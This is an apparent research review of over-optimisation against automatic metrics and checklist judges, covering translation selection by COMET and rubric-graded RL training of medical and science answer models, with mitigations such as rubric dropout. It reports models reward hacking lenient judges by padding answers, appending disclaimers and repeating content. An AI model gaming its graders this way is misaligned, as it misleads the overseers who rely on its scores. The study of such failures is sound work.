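Neural metrics are trained on much the same human ratings and often have similar architectures, so they can share errors. Suppose that each of two metrics equals true quality plus a shared error and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.5 for each error. If a system selects translations by one metric, quality is expected to rise by 1/2 = 0.5 points for each point gained on that metric. The other metric, which nobody optimised, is expected to rise by (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 points, because selection also favours the shared error. It therefore overstates the real improvement by half.

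By the same arithmetic, selecting by the average of these two metrics instead of by one increases the quality gain by about 7% for the same number of candidates. Adding more metrics with the same shared error can't bring the total increase above about 15%. The same limit applies to ensembles of reward models that share flaws.

Zouhar and colleagues give examples of metric errors caused by gaps in the ratings. COMET gave empty English-to-German translations an average score of 0.335 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.837 for a real system. They attribute this to the training data, which probably contained no empty translations rated zero. When they used Ukrainian translations instead of the required Russian ones, the score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797, while unrelated sentences in correct Russian scored 0.463. They recommend scoring empty and wrong-language outputs as zero and using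 a string metric as a further check. A second neural metric trained on the same ratings would have been no more likely to learn these cases.

String metrics make different errors from neural metrics, but they are poor measures of quality. Pombal and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings from the 2024 WMT competition, using pairs of systems that included a version of Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR. They scored each metric on each pair as 1 minus the difference between the p-values with which the metric and the human ratings favoured one system, so a higher score means closer agreement. The average was 0.596 for chrF. MetricX (0.822) and XCOMET (0.820) did no better than COMET (0.828), the metric that had chosen the Tower-v2 translations. A fall in chrF after neural MBR may therefore reflect a loss of quality or only freer wording, and Pombal and colleagues leave open how much of the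 disagreement is real.

They also propose a correction, MintAdjust, which learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help to choose. The prediction replaces the COMET score of the MBR translations. Agreement with human ratings was 0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. Among the strongest systems, it improved more, from 0.678 to 0.685. Another set of input metrics and training systems reached 0.866 across all pairs, but this was the best of many configurations compared on the same test data, so it is probably optimistic.

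### What human ratings add

In the 2024 competition, Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR ranked first by automatic metrics on all 11 language pairs. The human ratings did not confirm this ranking, and GPT-4 had the highest human ratings for English to Chinese. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion between COMET and the human scores that they had measured between COMET and chrF. The comparison with human scores was needed to show that the COMET gain was inflated, because a disagreement between two metrics does not show which one is wrong.

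Researchers can also use human ratings to detect when a metric lead no longer predicts human preference as it usually does. According to earlier research cited by Pombal and colleagues, when one system leads another by more than one COMET point, people normally prefer it over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure overestimates human preference when COMET has been used to choose the translations.

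Metrics are weakest when candidates are close in quality, as they often are in MBR. Gehrmann tested whether CometKiwi could pick the translation that people had rated higher in difficult pairs, where the human ratings differed little. It was right for 86% of English-to-Chinese pairs, better than much larger language models, but for only 59% of pairs translated into English from German or Chinese, compared with 50% for guessing.

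More recent work tries to separate selection from evaluation, though people still check only part of the results. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with CometKiwi alone and evaluates them with five other metrics, all of which use human references. Human raters assess one of its seven language pairs, English to Japanese. An evaluation metric that uses references can still depend on the metric used for selection. In the experiments by Pombal and colleagues, selecting training data with the reference-free version of XCOMET also gave the highest score on the version that uses references.

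New human ratings are not entirely independent of the metrics either. Amrhein and Sennrich raise the possibility that the raters whose scores were used to train COMET did not penalise wrong numbers. If new raters overlook the same errors, their ratings will confirm the metric's mistake, though a count of mistranslated numbers would still reveal it.

### Stopping on a second metric

Teams that cannot afford human ratings throughout an optimisation might use a second metric to decide when to stop. Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) propose this rule in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, but their search optimised the choice of test texts, not the translations. To find topics that current systems translate badly, the search sampled texts from about 3,000 topics, had several systems translate them, and returned most often to the topics with the worst scores. These scores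 came mainly from GEMBA, a prompt that asks Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade a translation. They checked the results with MetricX, a neural metric unrelated to Gemini. Higher numbers here mean harder texts.

| Guide | MetricX difficulty, step 2,000 | MetricX difficulty, step 20,000 | GEMBA difficulty, step 2,000 | GEMBA difficulty, step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 17.3 | 20.1 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| GEMBA | 11.9 | 12.7 | 16.6 | 23.6 |
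| Average of both | 14.1 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 18.0 |

When MetricX guided the search, its difficulty score rose while GEMBA's fell, so the search was over-optimising and increasingly finding texts that only MetricX scored as hard. When GEMBA guided it, both scores rose. Xu and colleagues conclude that guiding the search by the average of the two gives the best trade-off, but this depends on how the scores are weighted. With equal weights, the search guided by GEMBA alone has a higher final average (18.2) than the combined search (16.7).

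Under the stopping rule, GEMBA guides the search, which ends when MetricX stops improving. MetricX difficulty reached 12.7 by step 6,000 and stayed there, while GEMBA difficulty rose only from 23.2 to 23.6 over the next 14,000 steps. Stopping at step 6,000 would have saved 70% of the work with almost no loss in difficulty. This run cannot show that the rule prevents damage, because MetricX never fell.

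Using GEMBA to decide when to stop the search guided by MetricX would have been a harder test. GEMBA difficulty was already falling between steps 2,000 and 4,000. It is unclear whether it had risen before that, because the paper gives 8.03 as the starting value for GEMBA in one place and for MetricX in another. If 8.03 is the GEMBA value, the GEMBA score had already dropped to 6.5 by step 2,000, and the search should have stopped even earlier.

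The rule could also apply to a search over translations, but errors that both metrics share would make the search stop later. The second metric would also no longer be held out, so the team would need new human ratings or a third metric to measure the result.

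## Medical and science answers trained on checklists

A translation metric gives a whole sentence one number, so a researcher who suspects that the score is too generous has to work out which errors the metric missed. A checklist judge gives a separate verdict on each requirement, and a stricter judge can grade the same requirements. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used these separate verdicts to study models trained to answer medical and science questions. They found two ways in which a rising checklist score can mislead. The judge used in training may credit an answer with content it lacks, or the checklist may omit qualities that matter, so that even a judge that applies it correctly scores the worse answer higher.

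### The reward and the two judges

The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with criteria written by language models. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria each on average. The judge reads the question, the answer and the whole rubric, and returns a verdict g for each criterion, 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The reward is

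R = [Σ w·g over desirable criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable criteria] / Σ |w| over all criteria

An answer earns credit for meeting desirable criteria and for avoiding undesirable ones. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. All the weights in the training data were positive, so in practice the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. A fault could lower the score only if a criterion ruled it out, such as one requiring the answer to contain no medically incorrect statements.

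The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it with GRPO for five passes through 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. They did four runs, one with a weak judge and one with a strong judge in each domain, and kept all other settings the same. They chose the judges by comparing several candidates' judgements with the reference panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model.

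| Judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all verdicts, since each row adds up to 100%, although the paper calls them false-positive and false-negative rates. The share of unmet criteria that a judge wrongly credits must therefore be higher than the false-positive figure. The panel gave the untrained model about 30% of the available weight in science, so GPT-4o-mini probably credited more than a quarter of the criteria the panel rejected. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run than GPT-OSS-120B, which is one reason developers still use judges like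 it.

The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplies the held-out score. The *reference reward* applies the same formula to the panel's unanimous verdicts. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria.

### New credits that the panel rejects

During training the judge credits more and more criteria, and some of the new credits reflect better answers. To separate these from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 25 steps and graded its answers to 300 test prompts in each domain. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge credits it for the current copy and did not credit it for the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects:

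exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

In the ten-item example, the lenient judge credited 5 items at first and 9 later. If it kept its first five, it credited 4 new ones. The panel's count rose by only 1, so the panel accepts one of the new credits and rejects three, which gives an exploitation rate of 75%. The transfer ratio was 25%. The two figures add up to 100% if the items have equal weights and neither judge changes its verdict on any other item.

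Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge using models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models received higher reference rewards, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

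This rate can rise even if the model is not getting better at exploiting the judge. Suppose 6 of 10 new credits in an early interval are deserved and 4 are not, a rate of 40%. If the model later runs out of real improvements and only 2 new credits are deserved, the same 4 mistaken credits give a rate of 67%. The reward curves are therefore needed as well. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference reward rose from 0.246 to about 0.379 between steps 250 and 350, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score peaked at or very near the end. In the science run, the reference reward rose from 0.302 to 0.357 at step 250, then stayed slightly below that level and ended at 0.353. The medical run therefore reached over-optimisation, while the science run mainly stopped improving. Both models still finished well above their starting scores.

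A test on existing answers would have given little warning of this. Measured against expert labels, GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B reached 80.2 and 80.1. The gap was only four to six points, but most new credits were wrong in the run that used GPT-4o-mini, and most were right in the run that used GPT-OSS-120B. COMET's weakness on numbers was similarly hard to detect until the metric was used to choose outputs.

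The expert labels also make the strong-judge results harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a criterion does not count as rejected when the panel is split, but this assumes that unanimous rejections are correct. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. In addition, the experts graded GPT-4 models' answers to other prompts, so their labels do not test the panel on answers from models trained to score well with a judge.

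### The later fall on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark with different questions and criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and its developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues give two examples: an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. In the 3,474 conversations they graded, about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

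The score for one conversation is

score = (sum of the points for all criteria that hold) / (sum of the positive points available)

An answer can score below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the benchmark averages scores over conversations before limiting the mean to between 0 and 1. Suppose a question has desirable criteria worth 7 and 5 points and an 8-point penalty for dangerous advice. An answer that meets the first criterion but gives the dangerous advice scores (7 − 8)/12 = −0.08. The training formula would give it 7/20 = 0.35 because the denominator includes the penalty. The two formulas rank answers to a single question in the same order, but their absolute scores are not comparable.

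For each saved model, GPT-4.1 graded answers to the same 1,000 conversations.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, based on the scores in the paper's appendix (the paper's text has a quarter). The model trained with the strong judge kept 97% of its gain. A team that saw only GPT-4o-mini's scores would have kept training for at least 250 steps past the best model.

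HealthBench is a useful check because physicians wrote its criteria and the training never used them. The grader, GPT-4.1, is less independent because its developer also made both training judges and one member of the panel. Even so, on 3,000 examples graded by physicians, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more (macro-F1 of 0.707) than the physicians agreed with one another (0.681).

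Wang and colleagues added biases to a judge themselves, which provides causal evidence that such biases can produce these losses. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench tasks with and without a bonus for an irrelevant feature. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for phrases of blessing only to 43.2. A bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. Six of their eight combinations of task and bias led to reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. It began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. The grading errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs are probably easy to find for the same reason, since an answer that nearly meets a criterion is usually relevant.

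### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the explanations from all four judges, and asked it for one sentence on why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types.

One criterion from the medical set illustrates all three types. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers in the table are invented.

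| Type of error | Share of cases | An answer that a judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compound: the answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." (No mention of dilution) |
| Implicit as explicit: the judge supplies something the answer leaves unstated | 34.6% | "A slightly low blood count is normal in pregnancy, even though the body is making more red cells." |
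| Imprecise verification: the answer has the right topic or a related idea, but not the required claim | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes a great deal during pregnancy." |

In most partial-compound errors, the criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. These errors made up 32.9% of all cases. Errors over lists, where the answer named fewer items than the criterion required, accounted for only about 3%. In about half of the implicit-as-explicit cases, the judge inferred a main claim that the answer did not state. In the other half, the answer stated the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. In the largest group of imprecise verdicts, which made up 21.1% of all cases, the judge checked only the general topic.

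These errors occurred even though the judges' instructions required an answer to meet every part of a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical training, called "vacuous credit", in which judges give high scores to answers that lack the required information or action.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from a general limit of rubric grading rather than one model's weaknesses. The method may also have contributed to the similarity. The instructions required GPT-5.4 to describe only a structural requirement that the judge had failed to enforce, never the subject matter. They were also based on the assumption that the training judge was wrong, so any mistakes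 by the panel became examples of the same few types. The paper reports no human check of the sorting.

### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

Computing the exploitation rate requires three expensive judges to grade every saved model's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*, which compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in its prompt.

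1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Compute the log-probability that the model assigns to each answer with the rubric present, and divide by the number of tokens (words or word fragments).
3. Compute the same quantity for the same answer with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the figure from step 2 from the figure in step 3, and average over all the answers.

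In symbols, with L for an answer's length in tokens:

gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)] / L

If the average log-probability per token is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.4. A typical token is therefore e^−0.4, or about 0.67, times as probable without the rubric as with it. If training narrows the gap to −0.2, the factor rises to 0.82. The expected gap is never positive, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the model's answers with and without the rubric. A gap near zero means the model answers almost the same way without the rubric as with it.

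This target is sensible only if the model writes good answers when given the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, answers written with the rubric earned a reference reward of 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 afterwards. Without the rubric, the reward never exceeded 0.38. The model could therefore meet most of the criteria from the start when given the rubric, and training taught it to meet some of them without it.

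In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run can easily show a high correlation, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward in every run. In the medical runs with the weak judge, both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For the largest model, the gap peaked at step 325 and the reference reward at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

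Longer answers do not explain the result. Average length grew 4.1-fold in the medical run with the weak judge and 2.8-fold in the run with the strong judge, but the gap stopped closing only with the weak judge.

The signal measures only how close the model gets to answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it misses anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end and gave no reason to stop, even though judges who compared the answers without the rubric thought the answers had become worse.

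### More complete answers that judges rate lower

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel choose between answers to 500 prompts from the final medical model trained with the strong judge and from the untrained base model. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't.

On 304 of the 432 prompts without ties (70%), the rubric verdict favoured the trained model and the rubric-free verdict favoured the base model. The reverse happened on only 8. The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so weak judges can't be the main explanation.

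The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. They saw every pair in both orders. The last column gives the changes when the judges compared the two models' answers to HealthBench conversations.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
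| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness improved clearly. The average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. With GPT-5.4 alone as the evaluator, the overall medical rating fell by 0.95 after training with the strong judge and by 2.26 after training with the weak one. The science rating fell by 0.31 with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one. A better training judge therefore reduced the decline considerably, but even in science with the strong judge, where the decline was smallest, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons.

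The HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 over the same training, while the rubric-free rating of the answers to its questions fell from 4.64 to 4.41, so the score did not reveal this problem. HealthBench, like the training rubric, is a list of criteria that mostly reward content. It could show that a training judge had misapplied its rubric, but it was poorly suited to detecting a fault common to both rubrics.

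Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the experiment with the same base model and medical prompts but a newer training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Weighted rubric coverage, graded by GPT-5.4, rose from 22.6% to 35.7%. The share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's on only 3.1% of prompts.

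In one example, a user asked whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine would help. The trained model gave a reasonable answer, wished the user well and signed off as "Qwen". It then added a list of emergency symptoms, signed off again, and started a "detailed" version that repeated the same causes and medicines. This continued until the answer broke off mid-sentence. In a physics problem, the model correctly calculated the work done around a circle as 2π. It then added a verification step that wrongly called the force field conservative, which would make the work zero, and repeated 2π with a muddled explanation.

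### Criteria for presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics specify what to include much more fully than what to avoid. A rubric can list the facts, warnings and formatting a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be misleading or bloated. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. *Presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content, accounted for 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither class. The last two rows of the table are absence-based.

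| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
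| No errors, which the judge must verify | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Overall, the trained model met 42.5% of presence-based criteria, up from 27.6% before training, and 49.6% of absence-based criteria, down from 51.6%. The first change added about 13.4 points to the score out of 100, and the second removed about 0.2. If the trained model had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only 4.3 points and still scored well above the base model. Its largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to append to any answer, but the rubric-free judges rated it slightly lower for safety.

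HealthBench is less one-sided, with 76.1% of its weight on criteria that reward including something and 22.5% on criteria that reward leaving something out, and the quality losses there were smaller. This fits the explanation, but the model's answers to HealthBench questions also grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, which could account for the smaller losses instead.

Longer answers can cover more criteria even without training. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same clinical questions, and their rubric-based scores rose with length. But the judges may not be rewarding length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), one family of models wrote answers of about 230 characters and another wrote about 520, yet their average scores were almost equal,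 at 0.875 and 0.868. Within each question, longer answers scored higher because they covered more of the criteria. A rubric that doesn't penalise length therefore encourages a model to add sentences that might earn credit.

Some newer evaluations include such a charge. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes the length adjustment used for HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark:

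adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The value of c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional, and the report uses 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original. Neither value was designed for Mahmoud and colleagues' sample, but applying them shows roughly how much length matters. With the smaller value, the rise from 0.212 to 0.308 becomes a rise from 0.210 to 0.266. With the larger one, it becomes a small fall, from 0.207 to 0.195. Whether training improved the model on HealthBench therefore depends partly on how heavily a reader would penalise the extra 1,400 characters.

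### Evidence about the cause

The evidence against the rubrics is correlational. For each prompt, Mahmoud and colleagues compared eight saved versions of the model and subtracted the prompt's average from every measurement to remove the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts. The share of presence-based criteria met correlated with length (0.53), the number of factual claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). For absence-based criteria, the correlation with length was about zero. Subtracting the averages does not remove the effect of training time, so any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

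Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting the criteria as a natural next experiment. Ryu and colleagues did this by having a language model increase the weights of the absence-based criteria and then training again. The win rate against the base model rose only from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical test set, and it fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench. Adding two general criteria, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, raised the medical win rate to only 4.3%. Scoring each sentence of the answer for necessity and correctness, and combining those scores with coverage, raised it to 68.0%.

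These results support the view that the reward did not penalise bad content, but they also suggest that the weights were not the only problem. Existing absence-based criteria cover particular faults, and a model can avoid those while adding other unnecessary or incorrect sentences. The small number of such criteria also limited the reweighting test. Doubling the weight of criteria that make up 8.6% of the total would raise their share only to about 16%.

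Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts and not the variation between runs. They found similar results for three model sizes, which makes it unlikely that the first failure was an accident of one run. Ryu and colleagues' experiment makes this unlikely for the second failure too, although they used the same instructions for the rubric-free judge as Mahmoud and colleagues, and one of the same judge models.

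### Whether the rubric-free judges are right

The instructions for the rubric-free judges may have favoured the base model. The judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score an answer listing many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors without regard to length. An answer with one or two wrong claims received 5, and one with five or more received 1. At the same error rate of 10%, a base answer with 20 claims would have 2 errors and score 5, while a trained answer with 60 claims would have 6 errors and score 1.

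This may be close to what happened. The share of presence-based criteria met correlated with the number of wrong claims, but had almost no correlation (−0.008) with the proportion of claims that were wrong. Counting errors is defensible, because a patient who acts on a false statement is harmed however accurate the rest of the answer is. But the fall in factual correctness does not show that the model's individual claims became less accurate.

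Ryu and colleagues show how much the instructions can matter by testing several trained models with Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and then with another published set. One model had trained with extra criteria for precision, but its answers were still almost three times as long as the base model's. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. They report no result under the second set for the model trained on ordinary coverage, whose answers were longer still. The 78.4% preference for the base model therefore depends on one definition of a good answer, and another reasonable definition might give a much smaller majority or even reverse it.

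*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that model judges of medical answers usually favour longer ones. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places in the ranking. Ordinary length bias would have favoured the longer answers here, so the judges' preference for the shorter base answers must come from real faults in the longer ones (such as the repeated sign-offs and the contradictory physics step), from the instructions, or from both.

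Physicians could settle the matter better than another set of instructions could, but none compared the base and trained answers. Studies of other answers suggest that model judges are more reliable on correctness than on general quality. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that the best model judge agreed with physicians on correctness almost as well as physicians agreed with one another. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.694 between the model and physicians and 0.709 among physicians. *HealMed* (2026) averaged ratings of completeness, safety and three other qualities, and found that agreement between a model and medical experts varied widely by language, with a concordance of 0.77 for Thai answers and 0.11 for Japanese ones, though there were only 15 questions in each language. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends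 checking a model judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

A panel of physicians would also disagree on some answers. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose between two medical answers, and all three agreed on 55.2% of pairs, so two physicians picked at random would have agreed about 70% of the time. A comparison of the base and trained models would need several physicians per pair. They would need to judge missing information, false statements and unnecessary text separately, because the trained model improved on the first and apparently got worse on the other two.

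## Changing the checklist reward during training

In the medical and science runs that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, each prompt kept the same checklist throughout training. A model that finds a shortcut to earning credit for one item can therefore use it at every later step. If the item recurs across prompts, as "well-organized" does, the same shortcut works on all of them. Several groups have tried to prevent this by varying which items count, writing items that are harder to meet with a shortcut, or adding new items as the model changes.

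### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout, which Yang and colleagues proposed in August 2026, removes a random subset of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. The fraction removed, f, is usually about 30% or 50%, and at least three criteria always remain. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the answer meets. The judge still grades the whole rubric in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

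All 16 answers to a prompt must be scored on the same kept criteria, because GRPO rewards an answer only for scoring higher than others in its group. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, answer A meets the first three, and answer B meets the first two. If the reward used the last two criteria for A and the first two for B, A would score 0.5 and B 1.0, and training would favour the worse answer. If the reward used the same criteria for both, A might tie with B but could never score below it.

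Averaged over many random selections, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same factor, 1 − f, which GRPO's standardisation removes. Dropout also adds noise, which depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. If a is an answer's lead on one criterion (the criterion's weight times the answer's advantage on it), the variance of its total lead is f(1 − f) times the sum of a² over all criteria. With f = 0.5, an answer that leads by 4 points on a single criterion has an expected lead of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. An answer that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria has the same expected lead but a standard deviation of only 1. Training thus gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a trick that wins one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

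Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One medical rubric concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its criteria cover the upper age limit: a statement that the injury is less common after age 5, an explanation of the decline after that age, and a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If r equivalent criteria are each dropped independently with probability f, the requirement disappears only when all of them are dropped, with probability f^r. For three criteria, this is 12.5% at f = 0.5 and 2.7% at f = 0.3. Dropping the three together raises the probability to f, or 50% and 30%. Before training, Yang and colleagues group criteria with similar wording into blocks that are dropped together.

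### Late gains and earlier peaks

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions outside the training set. Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades were used as the gold score. The medical models answered 1,000 questions from HealthBench Hard, and the science models answered 368 from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions.

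Without dropout, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The proxy gap widened from 29 points to 44. In the table, "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Highest gold score | Late gold score | Late proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
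| Medicine, 30% dropout | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, 30% dropout | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping half the criteria raised the late gold score by 1.9 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, but did not stop over-optimisation. The science model with 50% dropout still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. At step 600, its training judge marked 88.3% of the criteria as met, and the gold judge disagreed on about two in five of them.

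Stopping the ordinary runs at their peaks would have given scores of 31.2 and 67.5, higher than the late averages with dropout. Each peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, so it tends to overstate the true score. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest would be about 2 points too high on average. An error of that size could account for the 1.1-point advantage of stopping early in medicine, but not the 10.1-point advantage in science.

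Stopping at the peak also requires the gold judge during training. The gold judge costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, and a team that uses it to choose a checkpoint needs another held-out criterion. Dropout reduces what a team loses by training for too long. This benefit persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the data.

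The medical gain is small compared with the variation between runs. Nearly every setting had only one run, but the 4-billion-parameter medical model had two runs with 50% dropout. Their late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout scored 23.2. The science results are more convincing because both dropout rates raised the late score at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

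Dropping similar criteria together (block dropout) gave a further 0.8 to 2.2 points over independent dropout in five of the six combinations of subject and model size. For the sixth, the 4-billion-parameter medical model, Yang and colleagues report a gain of 2.8 points, based on the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than independent dropout.

Much of the science gain came from criteria that require analysis. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model met 55.9% of the criteria requiring a comparison, up from 41.9%, while its rate on criteria requiring an example rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%. Without dropout, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science all of them reached the length limit. Some of the fall in the gold score may therefore come from answers that were cut off before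 they reached the required content.

### Whether judge bias could produce the fall

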